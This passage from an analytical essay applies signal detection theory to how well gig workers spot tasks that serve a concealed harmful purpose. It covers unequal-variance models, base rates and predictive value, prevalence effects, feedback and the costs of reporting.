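Unequal widths can reverse the ranking of Groups A and B. If the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, s is 0.67, and d_a is 0.50 for Group A but only 0.39 for Group B. The two groups tie when the harmful curve is about 1.3 times as wide. Group B's apparent advantage therefore depends on an assumption about the widths that cannot be checked from its two rates, because any single pair of rates fits curves of many widths.

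Widths of this kind are common in vision research. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. It used confidence ratings to estimate that the curve for trials with a target was on average about 1.5 times as wide as the curve for trials without one. The conventional d′ averaged 1.85, 29% higher than the average d_a of 1.43. The conventional d′ overstated performance most for people with strict criteria, which Group B would have.

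The equal-width assumption may, however, hold for phishing. Martin, Dubé and Coovert (2018) tested this in *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing*, using a simulated online inbox that included ordinary phishing emails and spear-phishing emails, which attackers tailor to their target. They found that the equal-width model was adequate, so researchers could use d′ without fitting the more complicated model. The degree of targeting changed the distance between the centres of the curves but not their widths.

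This is the more relevant result for a worker reading a listing, since she is judging a message rather than looking for a faint pattern. But there is reason to expect harmful subtasks to vary more than phishing emails, because every phishing email has to get its reader to do something risky, such as opening an attachment or entering a password. A subtask may be as blatant as copying a stranger's credit card number or as bland as photographing a door, and a study that included both would probably have a wide harmful curve.

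Harmless tasks vary too. If researchers compared harmful jobs with odd but innocent ones, such as that of the man paid to stand in a Budapest square with a sign, the harmless curve could be the wider one. If they used only routine delivery jobs, it would be narrow. The ratio of the widths therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers select, so a result from one set of emails or listings may not hold for another.

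### When ratings are safer than a single d′

A single d′ is least reliable for comparing groups with very different false-alarm rates, like Groups A and B. When the false-alarm rates are the same, the group with the higher hit rate has done better at that level of caution, whatever the shape of the curves. A group with both more hits and fewer false alarms has also done better, whatever the shape. In other cases, the comparison depends on the model used to fill in the rest of each curve, and ratings are safer because they provide more measured points.

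Researchers can also calculate the AUC without assuming bell curves. Joining the three points from the photography example to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.71, just below the 0.72 from the fitted curve. This method tends to underestimate the area slightly, because the true curve bulges above the lines. Wixted considers the AUC often more robust than d′ for applied work, where researchers care more about how well people perform than about the mental process behind it.

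Estimating the slope takes more care because ordinary regression treats only one of the two rates as uncertain, although both come from samples. In Stanislaw and Todorov's six-point example, the slope is 0.99 when regression predicts hits from false alarms and 1.23 when it predicts false alarms from hits, while a program designed for rating data gives 1.28. A slope of 0.99 would wrongly suggest that the curves were equally wide. The slope would normally be even more uncertain with only three points, as in the photography example.

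Where confidence ratings are impractical, Miyoshi and colleagues suggest using response times, because people answer faster when they are surer. In their datasets, response times gave an average d_a of 1.36, close to the 1.43 from confidence ratings. The method might suit a laboratory study in which people judge many listings in a row. On a real marketplace, how quickly someone accepts a job probably depends more on when they check their phone than on how sure they are.

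Neither ratings nor response times can justify the assumption that all of a person's doubts add up to a single amount of suspicion. The photographer may worry that her client is a burglar, but she may also worry that he won't pay her. If she rates a listing "definitely suspicious" because the client has no payment history, the rating looks like evidence of a concealed purpose even though it reflects her worry about being paid. Asking about a specific kind of harm helps separate these worries, but it also tells her what to look for.

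The model also assumes that a person's criterion stays fixed throughout a set of tasks. Hakim and colleagues found that it probably doesn't. Their students tended to rate an email as more suspicious if they had given the previous one a high rating, and as less suspicious if most people had found the previous email suspicious. The effects were small, but shifts in the criterion make people's answers less consistent and so lower their measured sensitivity. Putting the tasks in a different random order for each person, as Hakim and colleagues did, at least keeps these shifts from consistently affecting the same tasks.

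Even when the AUC is accurate, two groups with the same AUC can differ in ways that matter in practice. In the photography example, the AUC is 0.72 and the hit rate is 32% when the false-alarm rate is 5%. A group with equally wide curves and the same AUC would have a hit rate of only about 20% at that false-alarm rate. The gap would narrow at laxer criteria, and at a false-alarm rate of 50% the second group's hit rate would be slightly higher, at 79% against 76%. A platform that could investigate only a few alarms would much prefer the first group, so a study should report the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate alongside the AUC.

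Researchers who want to measure sensitivity alone can avoid the criterion by showing people both listings side by side and asking which one serves a crime. If the equal-width model is right, Group A should choose correctly 64% of the time and Group B 70%, the same as their AUCs. But the photographer has no matched harmless listing to compare with her client's, and nobody tells her that a crime is involved. Her score on such a test would measure how much evidence she can find when she is looking for it, which may be far more than she would notice when she wants the work.

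## What is an alarm worth when harmful tasks are rare?

Hit and false-alarm rates describe how people react to tasks whose purpose a researcher already knows. A marketplace that receives a complaint from the photographer knows that she is suspicious, but not whether her client is a burglar. It needs the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alarms that concern harmful tasks. PPV depends both on how well people tell harmful tasks from harmless ones and on how common harmful tasks are.

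### Ten harmful tasks in ten thousand

Suppose workers on a marketplace receive 10,000 tasks, of which 10 serve a harmful plan. The base rate, p, is then 0.001. The workers suspect 80% of the harmful tasks and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected** | 8 | 999 | 1,007 |
| **Not suspected** | 2 | 8,991 | 8,993 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

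Only 8 of the 1,007 alarms, about 0.8%, concern a harmful task. The workers recognise four out of five harmful tasks, but they see 999 harmless tasks for every harmful one and raise an alarm on a tenth of the harmless ones.

The same counting works for any number of tasks, N. There are pN harmful tasks, which produce pN × H true alarms, and (1 − p)N harmless tasks, which produce (1 − p)N × F false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms makes N cancel out:

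PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In laboratory studies, usually about half of the tasks are harmful. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless tasks, the same workers would raise 4,000 true alarms and 500 false ones, a PPV of 89%. Only the mix of tasks changes between rows of the next table, so the workers' d′ stays at 2.12 and their AUC at 0.93.

| Base rate | True alarms in 10,000 tasks | False alarms | PPV |
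|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The table uses the same hit and false-alarm rates however rare harmful tasks are, but people may behave differently when such tasks are rarer.

For quick calculations, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after an alarm = [p/(1 − p)] × H/F

Before the alarm, the odds that a task is harmful are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies these odds by H/F, which is 0.80/0.10, or 8, so they become 8 to 999. The alarm is informative, but the task is still unlikely to be harmful.

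An alarm from Group A multiplies the odds that a task is harmful by 1.5, and one from Group B, whose workers have a different level of caution, multiplies them by 3. At any given base rate, an alarm from Group B is therefore stronger evidence, regardless of the widths of the bell curves. In the credit card experiment by Lasecki and colleagues, the ratio for the real-looking card against the fake one is 67.2/37.9, or about 1.8. If not finishing a job counted as an alarm and one job in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2 alarms in 1,000 would be right.

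### How good would the workers have to be?

Suppose the marketplace wants half of all alarms to be right and will accept missing half of the harmful tasks. The odds after an alarm must then be 1 to 1, so H/F has to be 999. With a hit rate of 0.50, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about 0.0005, or one false alarm per 2,000 harmless tasks. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.0005) is −3.29, d′ has to be about 3.3, compared with 0.75, the most defensible estimate from the credit card experiment. At a d′ of 3.3, the average harmful task would arouse more suspicion than 99.95% of harmless ones.

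Workers with a d′ of 2.12 could instead adopt a stricter criterion. The equal-width model predicts what would happen among the same 10,000 tasks:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

By the time half of their alarms are right, they miss 97% of the harmful tasks.

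Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software flagged all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

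Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. Several of the detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Axelsson also cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants to argue that most people lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. A marketplace's complaints team could well react the same way to a thousand mistaken reports about delivery firms.

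### The left edge of the ROC curve

When 1 in 1,000 tasks is harmful, a false-alarm rate above about 0.001 produces more false alarms than there are harmful tasks, so most alarms are wrong even if the workers catch every harmful task. On the ROC plot, most alarms are wrong everywhere to the right of a strip along the left edge that is about a thousandth of the plot's width.

That strip can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC, which is the average hit rate across the whole width, so a high AUC can be very misleading. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, a blog post on network security, describes a neural network that distinguishes malicious web addresses from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.987. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the network catches about 99% of the malicious addresses. But if one address in a million is malicious, only about one alarm in 100,000 is for a malicious address.

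One remedy is the *partial AUC*, which measures the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate gives the average hit rate over that range. Two groups in the photography example both had an AUC of 0.72. For false-alarm rates up to 5%, the average hit rate was about 23% for the first group, whose harmful curve was the wider of its two, and 12% for the second, whose curves were equally wide.

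Even the strictest answer on the scale, "definitely suspicious", had a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is fifty times the rate that matters when 1 in 1,000 tasks is harmful. The fitted curve for the first group predicts a hit rate of about 5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, but its predictions for all false-alarm rates below 5% come from the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve. Measuring that part of the curve directly would take judgements of many thousands of harmless tasks.

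A *precision-recall curve* plots precision, another name for PPV, against recall, another name for the hit rate. It shows the share of alarms that are right at each hit rate, which depends on the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of a classifier with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the same as Group A. Its precision is 0.6 when it sorts 10 positive and 10 negative cases, but 0.33 when it sorts 5 positive and 15 negative ones. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 0.6 both times.

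The photography ratings show how far precision can fall:

| What counts as an alarm | Hit rate | Precision if half of tasks are harmful | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely suspicious" only | 0.32 | 86% | 0.64% |
| Either "suspicious" answer | 0.55 | 73% | 0.27% |
| Anything except "definitely safe" | 0.76 | 60% | 0.15% |

Random guessing would give a precision equal to the base rate, which is 50% in one case and 0.1% in the other. A precision-recall curve from a laboratory study therefore holds only for the laboratory's mix of tasks. To apply it to a marketplace, researchers have to recalculate the precision at each criterion with a realistic base rate.

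*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always a better measure than the AUC when harmful cases are rare, though many researchers treat it as one. The AUC gives all false alarms equal weight, whereas the precision-recall area gives more weight to those that occur at a strict criterion, where few cases of any kind raise an alarm. This weighting suits a platform that can investigate only its most alarming reports, but not one for which a miss would be disastrous, because that platform should care most about the harmful tasks that look least suspicious.

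McDermott and colleagues also found that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. If account-creation jobs were often fraudulent and photography jobs rarely were, a training course could raise people's scores by teaching them about fraudulent accounts, even if it taught them nothing about photography jobs that help burglars.

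Medical statisticians object for a different reason. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls both the partial AUC and the precision-recall area "inadvisable" because they violate the principles of decision analysis. It recommends the ordinary AUC for measuring how well a model separates cases, and it describes decision curves, which show the net benefit of acting at different thresholds. A study of task-doers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting both the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate and the PPV at several base rates, since neither requires choosing an area measure.

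### Why a weak alarm can still be worth having

Even with a PPV of 0.8%, the alarms narrow the search considerably. A platform that reviewed all 1,007 suspected tasks could find 8 of the 10 harmful ones. It would have to review about 8,000 randomly chosen tasks to come across as many. If each review took five minutes, reviewing the suspected tasks would take 84 hours, or about ten and a half hours for each harmful task. That time might be well spent to prevent a burglary but wasted on preventing a fake restaurant review, so the value of an alarm depends on how serious each kind of error is.

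Suppose the review correctly identifies 90% of the harmful tasks that reach it and misclassifies 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 7 of the 8 true alarms remain, along with 10 of the 999 false ones, and the PPV rises from 0.8% to 42%. The alarm multiplies the odds that a task is harmful by 8, and the review multiplies them by another 90.

This works only if the second check draws on new evidence. A reviewer who reads the same curt listing that worried the photographer may worry for the same reason. Asking the client which firm the pictures are for, and then telephoning the firm, would provide new evidence. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* similarly suggests passing alarms to a second system that considers more context. Reports from several workers can also help. Three independent alarms, each with a ratio of 8, would multiply the odds by 512 and give a PPV of about 34%, but the alarms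 are not independent if all three people reacted to the same odd phrase.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a solution. The photographer can similarly carry on after one odd request, keep the messages, and report the client if a second request adds to her doubts.

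Some signs don't need a second check because harmless clients almost never produce them. If the false-alarm rate is zero, the PPV is 100% however rare harmful tasks are. A listing that asks for a hundred email accounts with a shared password has a false-alarm rate close to zero, but a request for photographs of an entrance doesn't.

### How common are harmful tasks?

These calculations depend on a base rate, and estimates of it differ widely. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) used keywords to count campaigns that paid crowds of workers for things such as spam, fake accounts and manipulated search results. Such campaigns made up 12% of those on Mechanical Turk, which enforced rules against spam jobs, in October 2011. On four smaller American sites, they made up between 70% and 95%.

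Almost a decade later, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino (2021) of the US Federal Trade Commission collected 2,609 campaigns from three small sites for *Bad Job*. They found that 1,526 of the campaigns were attempts to influence search results. A single client had posted 875 of those, so one client's arrival or departure can substantially change a site's base rate.

If 12% of tasks were harmful, the workers with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would be right in about 52% of their alarms. But these estimates cover only abuse that a researcher can recognise from the instructions. Someone paid to write a fake review, for example, can see what the job is, even if they don't know who profits from it. Yeung and colleagues warn that problematic campaigns may not be obvious from the details that clients provide.

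### Counting abuse on RentAHuman

The closest thing to a base rate for RentAHuman comes from Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings from February 2026. They separately labelled each listing as relevant to security or not, then discussed their disagreements. Their published agreement is κ = 0.86. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

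That figure doesn't fit the rest of their data. They disagreed about 24 listings, so they agreed on about 92%. If each of them marked about 17% of listings, roughly the share they ended up with, they would agree on 72% by chance alone, and κ would also be about 0.72. With 24 disagreements, κ couldn't be above 0.84 however the labels were divided. A κ of 0.72 would still mean that two people reading these listings mostly saw the same warning signs.

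The number of abusive listings is also uncertain. The study's table of abuse types adds up to 35:

| Type of abuse | Listings |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 |
| Help with one-time passwords | 1 |

Its table of screening rules, however, shows 51 listings that the researchers had labelled as relevant to security. The share of security-relevant listings is 11.6% by the first count and 16.8% by the second. Mehta and Deshkumar mention that two listings belonged to two types, but that would mean the first table covers fewer than 35 different listings, which widens the gap. They do not explain why the second table has 16 more.

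Both percentages are shares of listings, which is not quite the same as the share of tasks that workers receive. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, and a listing for 500 people to follow a social media account counts as one listing but up to 500 tasks.

The seven screening rules flag listings for features such as requests to create accounts, contact outside the platform, and many places at low pay. Of the 52 listings they flagged, 51 were on the researchers' list, a PPV of 98%. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as less than 2% false positives, which is the share of alarms that were wrong. The false-alarm rate is 0.4%, or 1 of the 252 listings that were not on the researchers' list.

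Both figures are probably too favourable. The researchers wrote the rules after they had settled the labels, then tested them on the same listings, so they could fit the rules to listings they had already read. They say that settling the labels first prevents circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing the original labels. But they also reconsidered two borderline listings that the rules had caught, and added both to the abusive ones. A fair test would use new listings that other people had labelled without seeing the rules.

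Even if the rules performed equally well on new listings, the 98% would not hold for rarer harms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, their PPV would be about 20%, assuming a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. That false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 252, which is also compatible with a true rate as high as 2.2%. At 2.2%, the PPV would be about 4%.

The biggest problem is that the labels are based only on the listings' wording, so a burglar's request for a week of entrance photographs might have been labelled harmless. Some harmless listings might also have been labelled harmful. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings asked people to telephone a public library, and the client may only have wanted its opening hours. None of the seven rules specifically targets requests to photograph a place or telephone an institution, so they would flag the burglar only if he also did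 something they do target, such as moving the conversation to WhatsApp.

The proportion of tasks with a well-concealed harmful purpose is therefore unknown, and it could be far above or below 1 in 1,000. Counting complaints wouldn't reveal it either. An FTC report on job scams (2024) cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Those people were the fraud's targets, whereas the photographer may never learn there was anything to complain about.

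Researchers can still calculate how common harmful tasks would have to be for half of the alarms to be right. Setting the PPV to one half gives a base rate of F/(H + F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For workers with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, this is about 11%, or one task in nine. If harmful tasks are rarer than that, most of these workers' alarms will probably be false.

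## Do people notice less when harmful tasks are rare?

A worker who suspects 80% of harmful tasks when half her tasks are harmful may suspect a smaller share when only one in a thousand is. In visual search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects, they usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, using "prevalence" to mean the base rate.

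*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial version of airport baggage screening, people missed about 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but about 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, so cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work, compared with 12% of the same cancers in the test session.

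The rarity of a particular kind of target also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Workers in a marketplace with plenty of fraudulent jobs could therefore still miss the burglar's photography job, because jobs of that kind are rare.

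### Rare attacks in an inbox

Reading a job listing is more like reading an email than searching a suitcase. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, which means it would fall as much between 20% and 5% as between 5% and 1.25%.

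The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each participant in the 1% group saw three attacks among 300 emails, so if the three groups were equal in size, that group faced only 33 attacks in total. Three more successful attacks would have raised its miss rate by nine percentage points. The experiment also tested only three base rates, which is too few to establish the exact shape of a curve.

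A later attempt to replicate the result failed. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. An effect is still possible, since people in the 1% group had few phishing emails to miss, but the evidence for one is much weaker in phishing detection than in visual search.

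If the effect holds for emails, a better spam filter would make people more likely to miss the attacks that get through, because attacks would be rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. A marketplace that removed most harmful listings could have the same problem with the rest. Sawyer and Hancock also consider the possibility of deliberately making an adversary less vigilant in this way. A burglar could try something similar by first giving the photographer several weeks of harmless errands.

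### Why people miss rare targets

People might miss more targets when targets are rare because they require more evidence before raising an alarm, stop looking sooner, or become worse at telling targets from everything else. The hit rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose workers start with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and then harmful tasks become rarer.

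| What changes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 |
| The criterion becomes stricter by half a standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| d′ falls by 0.5 and the false-alarm rate stays the same | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.62 |

The workers miss the same share of harmful tasks in both of the lower rows. But with a stricter criterion they raise fewer than half as many false alarms, so each alarm is more likely to be correct.

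Evidence from visual search mostly suggests that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets become rare. Both hits and false alarms usually fall, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports in a review of baggage-screening research. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect of rarity as largely, but not entirely, a change of criterion.

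Shorter inspection accounts for some of the rest. The baggage-screening review reports that people looking for rare targets examine fewer objects and are quicker to answer that no target is there. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, given an experiment whose summary the security writer Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people became more willing to say one was present and raised more false alarms, but they did not give their very frequent "present" answers any faster.

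Someone who stops looking before she reaches the important clue can't use it, however lax her criterion is. The photographer can read a short listing in seconds, so a shorter inspection might mean that she doesn't ask what the pictures are for or look up who occupies the building.

People may also miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The researchers did not manipulate mind wandering, so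 something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Mind wandering would better explain misses by a moderator who reads listings all day than by a photographer with one job to consider.

Sensitivity (d′) seems to change little with prevalence. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that d′ was largely unchanged when people judged colours. When people judged shapes, it fell in two comparisons, from 2.59 to 2.33 and from 2.51 to 2.26. The researchers suggest that faster responses may explain these modest drops.

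Rarity appears to increase misses even when the target is dangerous. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports that people missed rare threatening targets just as they missed rare harmless ones. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because its search task was relatively easy. Blatantly harmful tasks might also be easy to notice even when they are rare.

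### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After the first 200, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or told or paid them to be consistent.

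The same thing happened with threatening faces and with written proposals, which are more relevant to job listings. Participants acting as members of an ethics board decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion became laxer. If the workers in the table relaxed their criterion by half a standard deviation, their hit rate would rise to 91% and their false-alarm rate to 22%.

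Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback could explain the difference. Levari's participants were never told whether their answers were right, whereas people in many visual search experiments are. In the new experiment, 51 people judged coloured dots both with and without feedback, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% in both conditions. As blue dots became rarer, people became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't.

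The researchers suggest that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without it, someone may notice only that she is saying "blue" less often, conclude that she has become too cautious and start saying it more. With feedback, she learns that many of her mistakes are false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and she becomes more cautious.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern in visual search when targets appeared in 20% of displays rather than 80%. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when they were rare. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms.

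But feedback probably isn't the full explanation. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback after searches, and people still missed more of the rare targets. Their results might differ from Cox's because their targets were rarer or because their experiment had a very long run of searches.

People's prior knowledge of the base rate also matters. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, and neither changed significantly without it. But professionals who started without feedback were already strict, possibly because they were used to abnormal cells being rare at work. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which people who knew that targets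 were rare became stricter even without feedback. The shift towards a laxer criterion is most reliable when people receive no feedback, don't know the base rate, and are judging a category with no clear boundary, such as "blue" or "unethical".

A "suspicious" job has no clear boundary either, and the photographer rarely learns whether she judged one correctly, so she might become laxer and suspect more jobs. But she also knows from experience that most clients are ordinary. She would hear mainly about her false alarms, because a delivery firm can explain its pictures when she asks, while a burglar she failed to suspect won't tell her what she missed. That should make her stricter, so that she suspects fewer jobs. A stricter criterion seems more likely overall, but this is an inference from experiments in which people knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody has told the photographer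 to look for anything.

### Predicting the hit rate in ordinary work

A study in which half the tasks are harmful will probably overstate how many harmful tasks people notice in ordinary work, just as the test session overstated how many cancers the radiologists found in the clinic.

Researchers often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless items anyway, for practical reasons. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used as many phishing emails as genuine ones. It lists this as a limitation but points out that realistic proportions would require people to judge far more emails. If 1% were phishing, each person would have to read 3,000 emails to see 30 phishing ones.

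d′ may carry over better than the hit rate. If rarity mainly changes the criterion, d′ stays the same, and researchers can rearrange its formula to predict the hit rate at a different false-alarm rate:

z(H) = d′ + z(F)

On a marketplace where nearly all tasks are harmless, the share of tasks that draw an alarm is almost the same as the false-alarm rate, F, so the platform can estimate F without knowing the purpose of any task. Suppose that workers had a hit rate of 80% and a d′ of 2.12 in a study with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, and that similar workers on the marketplace raise an alarm on 2% of their tasks. Since z(0.02) is −2.05, the predicted hit rate on the marketplace is Φ(0.07), or about 53%.

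This prediction assumes that the study and the marketplace both count the suspicions people voice. It also assumes that people read listings as carefully at work as in a study, which is doubtful if they spend less time inspecting each listing when harmful tasks are rare.

The predicted hit rate also depends on the widths of the two bell curves. If reactions to harmful tasks were 1.5 times as variable as reactions to harmless ones, it would be 63% instead of 53%. The conventional d′ would also rise as people became stricter, so a study could find the same d′ at two base rates even if sensitivity had fallen.

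### Attempts to counter the effect

Making people search longer or more thoroughly has generally not reduced the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a display they hadn't examined. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect.

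The effect did disappear when researchers changed the instructions, asking people to pick the object that most resembled the target instead of asking whether a target was present. But people following these instructions always pick something, so the method would be useless on a marketplace where almost every task is harmless. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had picked really was a target.

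Bursts of practice in which targets were common have been more successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier work. Only this one improved detection of rare targets. The bursts included feedback, while the ordinary searches around them did not. The bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with test items scattered through the work. Their 102 participants searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and received no feedback on them. In one condition, the researchers inserted a block of 50 extra displays, half with a T, and gave feedback after each. In another, they scattered 50 extra displays, all with a T, among the ordinary ones and gave feedback after each extra display. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and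 false-alarm rates stayed below 2.2% in every condition. People also took longer to decide that there was no T, averaging 3.0 seconds with the extra displays and 2.8 without them.

The benefit was specific to the targets people practised on. When participants looked for both a T and an O, their detection of each letter improved according to how often it appeared in the test items. Eye tracking suggested that the test items drew people's attention towards objects with similar features, without making them inspect more objects or changing their criterion. A further experiment suggested that test items work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

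Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately tells screeners when they spot one. It has mainly been used for training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly performance falls too low have to take remedial training. Becker and colleagues suggest that the planted images may also directly improve the detection of real threats, but their experiments used letters and student volunteers. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

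A marketplace could plant listings with a known harmful purpose, but it would have to decide what they should look like. Planted requests for fake accounts might help workers spot fake-account jobs without helping them recognise a burglar who wants photographs. Planted photography jobs could help only if they shared clues with real burglars' listings. Otherwise, they might just make workers suspicious of delivery firms.

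Rewards are another option. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. A platform could pay workers for reporting tasks that turned out to be harmful, but it would first have to find out what each reported task was for.

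## How does the cost of speaking up change what people report?

If the photographer tells the marketplace that her client may be a burglar, she will probably lose the job, whether or not she is right. If she says nothing and a burglary follows, most of the harm falls on other people. Signal detection theory can account for these consequences with a formula for the criterion that minimizes the decision-maker's average loss. For the photographer, that criterion can be so strict that she almost never reports anything, even though her sensitivity (d′) hasn't changed.

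### The cheapest criterion

Each of the four outcomes has a cost to the person deciding. Suppose that after reading a listing, the photographer puts the chance that it serves a harmful plan at q. The average costs of her two options are:

alarm: q·C_hit + (1 − q)·C_false alarm

silence: q·C_miss + (1 − q)·C_correct rejection

The alarm is cheaper when

q/(1 − q) > (C_false alarm − C_correct rejection)/(C_miss − C_hit)

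The numerator is how much worse off she is for suspecting a harmless client, and the denominator is how much better off she is for catching a harmful one.

Her estimate q should depend on the base rate, p, and on the listing itself. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a listing this suspicious occurs among harmful tasks than among harmless ones. Multiplying the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds q/(1 − q). She should therefore raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

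β* = [(1 − p)/p] · [(C_false alarm − C_correct rejection)/(C_miss − C_hit)]

If the two bell curves are equally wide, a task that arouses x units of suspicion has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives the position of the criterion above the harmless average:

k* = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′

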